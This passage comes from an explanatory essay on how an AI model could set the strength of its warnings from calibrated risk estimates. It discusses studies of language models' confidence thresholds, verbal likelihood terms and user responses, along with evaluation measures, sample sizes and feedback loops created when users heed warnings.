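In a follow-up paper, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues sorted those 160 recommendations by whether GRADE would allow them. Only 25 fitted one of the five exceptions, and 73 should have been conditional. Another 33 had better evidence than the panels had recognized, and the other 29 were statements of good practice. So the headline figure overstates the problem, but the panels gave strong advice that should have been conditional about three times as often as they used a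 legitimate exception.

Interviews with panel members, reported in *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016), suggest several reasons. Some members doubted that conditional recommendations were worth making or feared that people would ignore them. Others felt sure of a benefit even though they had rated the evidence as weak, and politics also played a part. The fear of being ignored had some basis, since *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that countries adopt the WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. A team that wants users to notice its particular hazard may have the same fear about weak warnings, which gives it a reason to ask for a minimum strength.

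Chong and colleagues examined eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) had weak evidence or no studies behind them. In five of the guidelines, every strong recommendation was like this. Three of those five dealt with emergencies, where good evidence is scarce and strong advice may well be right. The researchers could match about seven in ten of the recommendations with low or very low certainty to one of the exceptions, usually the life-threatening one, but none of the guidelines had named an exception as its reason.

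Some panels do better. According to *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, 91 of 104 strong recommendations on weak evidence were appropriate in one set of guidelines that used GRADE. Only 19 of 504 were appropriate in guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine.

The designer of an assistant can guard against the same drift by requiring a written reason for each floor, including the assumed threshold and the risk that the evidence can't rule out. The designer can also count how often a floor raises a warning above the step that matches the estimate. If that happens in a third of conversations, as it could with the 40 classes, the designer has to remove some floors, even if there is a good reason for each.

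## From the chosen rule to what the user hears

Each rule picks a step on the ladder. Whether the user benefits then depends on how closely the assistant follows the rule, how it words the warning and what the user does in response. With the house buyer's figures, a caution at a 5% risk costs buyers £800 on average. If the wording is so mild that buyers treat the caution as a mention, the average cost rises to £960, the same as if the rule had picked a mention.

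### Following the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models can make a decision with the same structure as a warning. A model makes a prediction, then either acts on it or hands the decision to a person. Handing over takes up the person's time, and acting on a wrong prediction costs $R$ times as much. The model should therefore hand over whenever its chance of being right is below

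$$1-\frac{1}{R}.$$

This threshold is 75% when a mistake is four times as bad as handing over. The house buyer's warning threshold is 3%, so the assistant should let the buyer skip the survey only if it is at least 97% sure that the house is sound.

The eight models were a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. They predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The prompt usually included a clue from similar cases and its accuracy, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The researchers could then see how accurate a prediction had to be before a model would act on it.

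When the prompt didn't mention costs, the models behaved very differently from one another. GPT-5-mini acted on most of its predictions once their accuracy passed 53%, whereas the smaller GPT-5-nano needed 91%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B tended to hand over even at the highest accuracies. The right threshold depends on costs that the prompt left out, so none of these is wrong in itself. But a company that switched models and kept the same instructions could unknowingly change how readily its assistant warns people.

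The researchers also estimated how accurate each model took itself to be. They left out the clue, counted how often the model handed over, and looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same rate. By this measure, GPT-5-mini put its accuracy at 80% on average, and the true figure was 78%. The close match came from large errors in opposite directions. On one group of loan applications, the model acted as if it were 38 points less accurate than it was, and on one group of comments as if it were 27 points more accurate. An assistant with this fault would warn some users far too readily and others hardly at all, while its average looked almost perfect. (The method is indirect. A model without a clue may hand over more often for reasons other than doubt about its accuracy.)

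Stating the penalties helped most when the model was also allowed to reason. The table shows how often two models made the right choice when the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for handing over. All the prompts included the accuracy.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
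| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, because it improved the model's predictions but also made the model act on them more often. Even in the best result in the table, the model chose wrong about one time in eight, on a problem that only requires comparing a given number with 75%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fixed the arithmetic by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of handing over. The model then made almost no errors at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film ratings, which its training had not included. But when the prompt no longer supplied the accuracy, only about 84% of its choices were right. It made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it.

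The 84% makes this look better than it is. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as handing over, the threshold is 98%, so any guess between 75% and 85% leads to the same choice, which is usually correct. At a ratio of four, where the accuracy of the guess mattered, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. With the buyer's threshold of 97%, a model that always guessed about 80% would warn everyone. It would in effect follow the severity-only rule, but its calculations would make the warnings look tailored to each house.

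A designer can make the task easier by telling the model the threshold instead of how bad each outcome would be. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer a factual question only if they were more than a certain percentage sure, and varied that percentage from 0 to 100. The researchers had already estimated each model's confidence in its answers from its internal probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling.

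The models declined more often as the threshold rose, unlike those in RiskEval, which had to work out a threshold from the penalty. But most gave their confidence the wrong weight relative to the threshold. If a model followed the instruction exactly, one extra point of confidence would offset one extra point of threshold. For DeepSeek's model, it offset 1.05 points, which is close to ideal. For Gemma 3 27B, the figure was 0.66, so it gave its confidence too little weight. Qwen's model (1.49) and GPT-4o (1.80) gave theirs too much.

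GPT-4o also had a strong general tendency to decline. In the fitted formula, the threshold at which it declined half the time was 1.80 times its confidence, minus 97.6 percentage points. That puts the threshold at only 46% when it was 80% confident, and at 82% even when it was 100% confident. If an assistant behaved like this when told to let buyers skip the survey only if it was 97% sure, it would warn most buyers however sound their houses looked.

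The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the number in it. With the wording that worked for the other models, Gemma declined less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed that confidence causally affects the decision to decline. They altered Gemma's internal activity along a direction that separates its more confident answers from its less confident ones. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activity towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence. The accuracy of its answers changed by less than six points. If warnings work in a similar way, anything that raises an assistant's confidence without adding evidence could make it object less. Having its own earlier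 verdict in the conversation might raise its confidence in this way.

These models answered trivia questions without writing out any reasoning, so newer assistants may follow such instructions better. Still, both studies give further reason to do the calculation outside the model. Ordinary software can correct the stated probability, compare the expected losses and pass the chosen step to the model, which then only has to write the warning.

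### Matching words to numbers

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could describe a forecast in suitable words. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities scattered around a central value, as if a forecasting system had run many times. Each model had to choose one of seven terms for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The imagined subjects included floods, cancer and restaurants.

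Most of the models usually chose the same words when they saw the same numbers again, and GPT-5.4 always did. The researchers scored calibration from 0 to 1 by checking whether stronger words went with higher values, and lowered the scores of models that used few of the available words. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the next best model scored 0.78. For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40. Giving the models the central value and a measure of the spread didn't raise the scores, so their difficulty was probably in choosing the words.

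The low uncertainty scores are partly a product of the test. Even the most scattered forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so it was reasonable for a model never to call one "completely uncertain", but the test penalized this. When the researchers measured the spread by its variance, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Likelihood terms also have published numerical ranges that a model could have learned, while "somewhat uncertain" has no agreed meaning. Against those ranges, GPT-5.4's likelihood terms were off by 8 points on average. Most of the other models' terms were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood.

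The lowest central value in the test was 5%, but the buyer needs different advice at 2% and at 4%, and the forager's risk is 0.1%. So even GPT-5.4's near-perfect score covers few of the probabilities that matter for warnings.

The models also chose from fixed lists, whereas an assistant writes its own warnings. A designer needs to know whether readers will recognise what the assistant writes as a caution when it is instructed to give one. One way to check is to have people sort a sample of warnings into the four steps without knowing which step each was meant to express.

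### How users respond

It would be natural to expect that people make better use of probabilities that are correct. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested this with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who played loan officers. Each participant went through 20 cases. Those in the rain experiment rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and those in the loan experiment rated how likely they were to approve the loan. Different groups saw the model's raw probabilities, probabilities corrected by isotonic regression, or versions of either with a further adjustment. (Another group saw outcomes unrelated to the forecasts, as a control.)

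Correcting the probabilities made almost no difference to people's trust in the model or to the correlation between their decisions and its predictions. This is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems, because the raw probabilities were off by only 6 to 9 points on average, which left little to correct. Correlation also measures how closely people followed the predictions, not how good their decisions were. If a rain forecast doubles every risk, people who respond in proportion to the number they see will follow it perfectly and still cancel too many picnics.

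Adding the further adjustment to the calibration did make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely in both experiments. The adjustment comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, in which small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. On the curve the researchers used, 2% feels like about 6% and 90% feels like 79%. They reversed the curve so that the number on the screen would feel like the right one.

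This adjustment would require an assistant to state false probabilities. To make a 2% risk feel like 2%, it would have to tell the buyer 0.4%. A buyer who compared that figure with the 3% threshold, or passed it on to a surveyor, would be using a number five times too low. A designer can instead measure how people respond to each step on the ladder and choose the step accordingly, which allows for their reactions without misstating anything.

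Showing people an AI's uncertainty can also change how sure they are of their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells in photographs were to be cancerous. They first practised with the correct answers, then with predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and the rest saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

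Only the people who had seen the over-cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and their average calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts. The novices had started out far too confident, giving almost half the cells a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. The cautious AI made the novices' estimates less extreme overall, but they didn't learn which cells they should be less sure about.

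If the same happens with warnings, an assistant that sounds worried about everything may make its users more anxious without making them better at recognising a dangerous plan. But the study involved a single session with one visual task, and it tested what people learned from the AI, not whether they took its advice.

The two experiments also found benefits from distorting the numbers in opposite directions. The prospect-theory adjustment pushed probabilities towards 0% and 100%, and people followed them more closely. The over-cautious display kept them nearer the middle, and people learned more from it. The best distortion therefore depends on whether the aim is to influence the present decision or to improve later ones, which is another reason not to distort the stated probability.

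A warning can also make people more wary without helping them decide what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 people who might use AI for health information. Some saw only the usual one-line disclaimer under a chatbot's replies, while others first read a series of cards about the risks of using AI, with examples. Average trust in AI was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. That rating was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

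Many participants wrote that they should be careful and check important information, but few described what they would check or how. Those who already understood AI well became more confident in deciding when to rely on it. The results are self-reports after scripted conversations, and the cards were about the AI's own faults, so they may not apply to a warning about a house or a mushroom.

Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers on other kinds of warning, which found that frightening messages generally work, and work better when they also explain how to respond. This suggests that every step on the ladder above a mention should include a specific precaution. For example, "Older houses can hide structural faults" worries the buyer, but adding "and a £600 survey would find them" gives the buyer something to do about it.

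None of these experiments measured how many people change a plan after a mild or a strong warning, which the house buyer's table of four steps requires. A designer could find out by randomly giving mentions or cautions to buyers whose risk is close to 3% and counting how many in each group order a survey. If the table's figures are roughly right, both steps cost these buyers about the same on average, so the experiment would do little harm.

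### Separating severity from confidence

The assistant could also state the severity of the harm and its own confidence separately. It might tell the forager, "This could kill you. I'm not sure it applies to your mushroom." The warning then keeps its force, and the user can see that it isn't a prediction of death. Users can also weigh the two parts themselves, which is useful when the assistant doesn't know their circumstances.

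Organisations that report on uncertain matters already make a similar separation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Each likelihood term means a range of probability, such as at least 90% for "very likely". Confidence levels run from very low to very high and depend on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. In medicine, GRADE similarly has separate ratings for evidence and recommendations.

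American intelligence agencies also define likelihood terms by ranges of probability, and their analysts may separately state how confident they are in a judgement. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for this work, forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This rules out sentences like "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely", which a reader could take to mean that an attack is likely.

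Neither set of likelihood terms suits warnings very well. The table applies them to the forager and to buyers at different levels of risk. For the IPCC set, it uses the narrowest of the seven basic terms that fits.

| Case | Probability of harm | IPCC term | US intelligence term | Warning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | 0.1% | Exceptionally unlikely | None (the scale starts at 1%) | Urgent objection |
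| Buyer | 2% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance | Mention |
| Buyer | 4% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance | Caution |
| Buyer | 8% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Clear warning |
| Buyer | 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely | Urgent objection |

In the IPCC's basic set, "very unlikely" covers three warning steps, and the person who most needs to stop hears the most reassuring phrase. The IPCC sometimes adds "extremely unlikely" for probabilities up to 5%, but that would still cover both the 2% and the 4% buyer. The two scales also have different terms for a 40% risk. For small risks, a frequency is clearer than either scale. The assistant could tell the forager that about 1 in 1,000 mushrooms matching this photograph and description would be deadly.

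The main objection to separate statements is that readers merge them. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe a case from 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category meant that processed meat can cause cancer, but it did not indicate how much it raises the risk. Many people were alarmed because they mistook a statement about whether a danger exists for a statement about its size.

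Someone who hears an assistant say "This could kill you, but I'm not sure" may average the two halves into a mild warning, or take "not sure" to mean "probably not". The user, rather than the designer, would then be treating ignorance as safety. The hedge would also undo a severity floor, because it would weaken a warning whose strength the floor was supposed to guarantee.

"I'm not sure" also has two meanings. The assistant might say it to a forager whose clear photograph shows a mushroom with a small but well-understood risk, or to one whose photograph is too dark to show anything. The second forager could learn a lot from a better photograph, but the first probably couldn't. The assistant could avoid the ambiguity by stating what it doesn't know: "Don't eat it. A deadly species looks almost the same, and your photograph doesn't show the base of the stem."

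This puts the instruction first and gives the uncertainty as a reason to follow it. The assistant also doesn't have to choose a word for how uncertain it is, which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found models did badly. For the buyer with fresh plaster, the message might be, "I would get a survey, because I can't see any cracks but new plaster can hide them."

A designer could easily test whether readers still merge the two parts by showing some people the warning with the statement about uncertainty and others the warning without it, then asking what they would do. If the statement makes more people willing to eat the mushroom, the designer should reword it or move it after the instruction.

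### What developers ask of their assistants

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, reorganised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI (2025) had already listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

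Anthropic asks for much the same. Its constitution for Claude (Askell et al.) includes calibration among its standards of honesty and says Claude should acknowledge "its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant".

Models may not do what their companies ask. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the update, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A designer who relies on an assistant to express its uncertainty therefore has to test whether it does.

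A duty to be truthful about uncertainty limits how an assistant can carry out each rule, though it doesn't determine how strongly to warn. It counts against telling the buyer 0.4% when the corrected estimate is 2%, even if 0.4% would feel more accurate. Under the severity floor, an assistant can honestly object to a plan that will probably turn out fine, because how strongly it objects is not a claim about probability. But if it tells the forager that the mushroom is probably deadly just to get their attention, it misrepresents the risk.

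## What calibration evidence would justify each rule

No rule suits every assistant, so a designer has to choose one based on past cases. The table lists the evidence that would support each rule.

| What past cases show | Rule they support |
|---|---|
| Stated probabilities do not put riskier cases above safer ones | Severity with the base rate |
| They rank cases well, and the same correction keeps working | Corrected probability |
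| They rank cases well, but the record is too short for a correction, and the designer knows roughly how often assessments are uninformative | Reliability discount |
| They rank cases well, but the distortion varies, or nobody knows how often assessments are uninformative | Probability range, with a severity floor for severe harms |
| They are accurate near the warning threshold | Stated probability, used directly |

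If the estimates don't rank cases, the base rate is the best number available. Estimates can also appear to rank cases when something else produces the ranking. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had AI agents state their confidence at every step of a task, then combined those numbers into one score per task. For GPT-5.1 on simulated household chores, one such score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.909. Replacing the stated confidence with random numbers gave 0.916, because the score mostly reflected how many steps the task had taken. A designer could run a similar check by ranking houses by age alone. If that works as well as the assistant's estimates, a separate base rate for each age group could replace them.

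A corrected probability is easiest to justify when the estimates rank cases correctly and only their scale is wrong. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model* tested a tool that predicts suicide after self-harm on 16,130 people seen at an English hospital, 106 of whom died by suicide within a year. The tool ranked people fairly well, scoring 0.73 on a measure similar to the AUROC. But there were only 56% as many deaths as it predicted, because suicide was less common than in the Swedish group used to develop it. An adjustment brought the predicted total into line, as expected, because the researchers fitted it to these same people. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* better tested whether a distortion is stable, by fitting a correction to outcomes from June to October and applying it to predictions from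 November to April.

The reliability discount suits subjects with few known outcomes, and a range makes sense when the designer would have to guess even the discount's two unknowns. If an assistant overstates the risk for some kinds of house and understates it for others, and the designer can't tell which kind a new house is, the range should cover both errors. For a severe harm, the top of the range will usually stay above the warning threshold, which is the argument for a floor.

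Raw estimates are good enough if they fall on the right side of the threshold, even if they are otherwise badly wrong. For the house buyer, the designer has to check the estimates around 3%, and also around 6% and 30% if the assistant uses all four steps.

### Errors that average out

Estimates can have a low average calibration error and still be inaccurate near the threshold, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an assistant gives each of 1,000 houses a 2% chance of a defect. None of the 500 brick houses has one, but 4% of the 500 timber-framed houses do. A designer who checks all 1,000 together finds 20 defects and a calibration error of zero. But the timber buyers lose an average of £800 each because the assistant didn't tell them to get a £600 survey.

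A model can also get worse at ranking its own errors without its calibration error growing. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) cites a test on Indonesian regional languages in which this happened. A designer who monitored only the calibration error would have kept using the estimates.

### Does the estimate beat the base rate?

A more useful test is whether people who act on the assistant's estimates end up better off than people who act on the base rate. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, adapted a measure of this from meteorology, the value score:

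$$\text{value score} = \frac{E_b - E_f}{E_b - E_p}.$$

Here $E_b$ is the average cost of acting on historical frequencies, $E_f$ the average cost of acting on the forecasts, and $E_p$ the average cost with perfect foresight. A score of 1 means the forecasts are as good as perfect foresight for this decision, and 0 means they are no better than the base rate. A negative score means people would do better to ignore the forecasts.

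In the earlier group of 1,000 buyers, going by the base rate meant warning everyone, which cost £600,000. Warning only the buyers of the 100 risky houses cost £240,000. With perfect foresight, only the 39 buyers of defective houses would pay for a survey, at a cost of £23,400. The value score is therefore 360,000 / 576,600, or 0.62. (On the four-step ladder, it is 0.57.)

Warning all 1,000 foragers costs £10,000 worth of food. If the assistant lets 900 of them eat their mushrooms and none is deadly, its value score is 0.90. If one is deadly, the score is about −100. When the possible harm is severe, a good score is weak evidence until the record is long enough to have included that harm.

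Gerlee and colleagues applied the value score to forecasts of severe flu seasons in the United States. The CU-BMA model had the highest average value score, 0.47, although it ranked second to last on the standard accuracy score. The model that ranked first on accuracy had an average value score of −0.10. Several models did worst when the loss was many times the cost of preparing, which is the usual situation for warnings.

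These figures depend on only seven seasons, one of which was severe. CU-BMA gave that season a 54.5% chance of being severe and every other season less than 39%. Its value score is therefore a perfect 1 at a threshold of 54% and zero at 55%. The researchers averaged over nearly all thresholds because they had no estimate of the real one, but the designer knows that the threshold for a survey is 3%.

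### How many cases it takes

To find out whether houses rated 2% really have a defect rate of $p_1$ and not $p_0$, a designer needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

houses with that rating and a known outcome. The constants are for a 5% significance level and 80% power. If the true rate is $p_0$, the designer has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is something else, and if it is $p_1$, an 80% chance of noticing.

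| What the designer wants to show | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is 6%, not 3% | About 320 |
| The rate is 4%, not 3% | About 2,500 |
| The rate is 2%, not 3% | About 2,000 |
| The rate is below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000, all harmless |
| The rate is below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000, all harmless |

The last two rows use a simpler calculation. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ is more than about $3/n$. So $n$ cases without harm support a rate below about $3/n$. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if none involves harm, and about 4,700 if one does.

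Detecting a dangerous underestimate takes fewer cases than justifying a decision not to warn. If 6% of the houses rated 2% are defective, checking 320 outcomes will probably reveal the underestimate. If the true rate is 2%, showing that it is below the threshold takes about 2,000 outcomes. A designer might reasonably accept weaker evidence for not warning about houses, because a 4% defect rate would cost each unwarned buyer only £200 on average.

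In the earlier track record of 2,000 invented houses, 24 of the 400 rated 2% had a defect. This suggests a true rate of roughly 4% to 9%. That range justifies a warning, but it is too wide to choose between a caution and a clear warning, because the threshold between them is 6%.

No designer will collect 300,000 outcomes for one species of mushroom, but fewer are needed if the base rate is known. Suppose the assistant rates 90% of all mushrooms safe. Since 1 in 200 is deadly, fewer than 1 in 100,000 of those rated safe will be deadly if the assistant mistakes fewer than about 1 in 550 deadly mushrooms for safe ones. A test on photographs of about 1,700 deadly mushrooms, with no such mistakes, would support that error rate. The photographs would have to be as blurred and badly lit as the ones foragers send.

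### Measuring calibration when the decision is unknown

The calibration decision loss covers users with any threshold, but no number of cases is enough to estimate it if every possible correction is allowed. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, avoid this problem by having people act on rounded probabilities, so that many cases share each value.

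The new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), uses a level of rounding that balances the rounding error against the measured loss. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, anyone who acts on the suitably rounded numbers loses at most four times the SCDL compared with reinterpreting them in the best possible way. This bound holds even if the assistant ranks cases in the wrong order, an error that measures limited to order-preserving corrections can miss.

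SCDL can also be estimated from fewer cases. Halving the error in the estimate takes roughly four times as many cases, compared with eight times as many for the best earlier measures with the same kind of guarantee. In an experiment with samples of 1,000, SCDL varied less from sample to sample than a binned version of expected calibration error in all four settings, although two other measures varied even less in one of them.

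The guarantee is too loose for the house buyer. The lowest average SCDL in that experiment was 0.016, which allows a loss of up to 0.064. If a loss of 1 represents £20,000, then 0.064 is £1,280, about twice the price of a survey. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure with this guarantee can become precise much faster than SCDL as cases accumulate. SCDL is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a general assistant than for deciding whether to warn someone whose threshold is known.

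### When a heeded warning hides the outcome

All these tests compare stated probabilities with what happened. But the stated probability is the chance of harm if the user goes ahead, and a successful warning persuades the user not to.

Suppose an assistant is perfectly calibrated, and buyers respond to its warnings as in the earlier four-step table. A few years later, the designer asks 4,000 buyers whether a hidden defect cost them £20,000.

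| Stated probability | Step | Houses | Defective | Buyers who ordered a survey | Losses reported | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Mention | 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 18 | 1.8% |
| 4% | Caution | 1,000 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 10% | Clear warning | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 40% | Urgent objection | 1,000 | 400 | 90% | 40 | 4.0% |

The assistant appears to overstate risk when judged by reported losses. It gave the last group a 40% risk, but only 4% of them lost money. It also appears to rank houses poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.59 for reported losses, compared with 0.81 for actual defects.

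A designer who trusted these figures would correct 40% to 4%. Buyers in the last group would then get only a caution, half of them would skip the survey, and the number who lost money would rise from 40 to 200. The next correction would change 40% to 20%, so buyers would get a clear warning and 80 would lose money. After that, the corrected figure would stay at 8% and the warning would stay one step too weak, so twice as many buyers would lose money as before the corrections began.

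Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how acting on a model's predictions can make the model look inaccurate. Their example is a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, fewer patients deteriorate, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Rain forecasts don't have this problem, because predicting rain doesn't prevent it. The researchers who tested warnings for Devon could check every forecast against the rain that fell, but an assistant's designer often has no comparable record of outcomes unaffected by the warnings.

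Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. They die sooner, and the model looks more accurate than before. Similarly, an assistant could tell a student that they will probably fail a course. If the student stops studying as a result and fails, the prediction will count as correct.

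van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in ranking ability means in a simplified setting with two kinds of patient. If nobody was treated before and the model now directs treatment to those at high risk, a fall in AUROC is a sign of benefit and a rise is a sign of harm. Warnings to house buyers fit that description, and the apparent fall from 0.81 to 0.59 came from surveys that saved people money. The researchers also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it has changed nothing. If an assistant's estimates match users' losses as well after it starts warning people as they did before, its warnings are probably having no effect.

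### Finding outcomes that warnings did not change

Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have come back to court.

For houses, the designer can avoid part of the problem by recording what surveyors find instead of what buyers lose. But only 10% of buyers order a survey after a mention, so getting 2,000 survey results for houses rated 2% would take about 20,000 buyers. For mushrooms, the evidence is lost when foragers throw them away. If 950 of 1,000 foragers do so and the other 50 eat theirs unharmed, the share of deadly mushrooms among the 1,000 could be anything from 0% to 95%.

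Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model retrained only on observed outcomes can end up as far as possible from the right one, even when its predictions influence nobody. They instead set lower and upper limits on the probability for each unobserved case and prepare for the worst case within those limits. This keeps the model within a known distance of the right one and brings it closer as the limits narrow. *Hidden Tails* (2026) also derives a range of risks that fit the observed outcomes, and shows which missing outcomes would narrow it most for their cost. The probability range is therefore the right rule when the designer can't recover the missing outcomes.

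The best way to test the assistant's estimates is to use past cases with known outcomes. A designer can show the assistant photographs from old surveys, record its estimates and compare them with the surveyors' findings. No buyer sees the estimates, so they can't affect anyone's decision. For mushrooms, the designer can use photographs of specimens that experts have identified, so the test doesn't depend on anyone eating them. The designer has to make sure that the assistant's training data did not include the answers. Archives may also be unrepresentative, since people who ordered a survey may already have suspected a problem.

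Where nobody knows the outcome, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody could tell whether they would have recovered, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or another condition had killed them first. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. Models that ranked the other patients about equally well gave very different estimates for this group, which a test on known outcomes alone would have missed. But bringing the researchers' own model closer to the experts generally made it less accurate for patients whose outcomes were known. Expert estimates can expose a gross error, such as a 2% rating for a house with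 an obvious crack, but they can't show whether the true rate is 2% or 3%, because the experts may share the same mistaken belief.

Outcomes for users who ignore a warning can help test the risk estimate, but these users may have had a good reason to ignore it. Suppose the assistant correctly tells 1,000 buyers that their houses have a 10% risk of a defect, and 200 of them skip the survey. For 100 of those 200, a relative in the building trade has already checked the house and found it sound. The 100 defective houses are all among the other 900, so about 11 of the 200 unsurveyed houses are defective. The designer would see a 5.5% risk and wrongly conclude that the assistant's estimate was nearly twice the true figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the same problem with judges who know things about a defendant that are missing from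 the records. In general, such data give only a range for the true risk.

Randomising the strength of the warning removes this bias, because the users who get a weaker one are no different from the rest. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospital units, although they warn that such trials are expensive and that the model may be out of date by the time they finish. For an assistant, randomisation is acceptable only if the harm is minor, such as a wasted afternoon, or if the risk is so close to the threshold that either step would be reasonable. Randomising warnings about wild mushrooms would be indefensible, because if 3,000 foragers with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death got no warning, about three would die.

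### When the evidence expires

A calibration record describes one model, used in one way by one group of people. Designers can seldom get a new record from the developer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, surveyed reports on major models released since GPT-4 and found that none included calibration measurements. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that an update to a commercial model may change its calibration, so the paper's findings apply only to the versions and dates tested.

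Some corrections still work after a model is updated. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate corrector alongside a model, then applied it to models trained in other ways. With one training method, the corrector improved both calibration and ranking at all three stages tested. With another, which changed the model more, the corrector became less consistent at later stages. A designer can therefore start with an old correction for a new version, but still has to test it.

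A cut-off that suits one model may be useless for another. In some of Matsnev's tests, agents rated how incomplete a request was and asked for clarification if the rating reached a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.75 on household chores, DeepSeek's model caught 98% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 caught under 4%. With a cut-off of 0.25, GPT-5.1 caught 62%.

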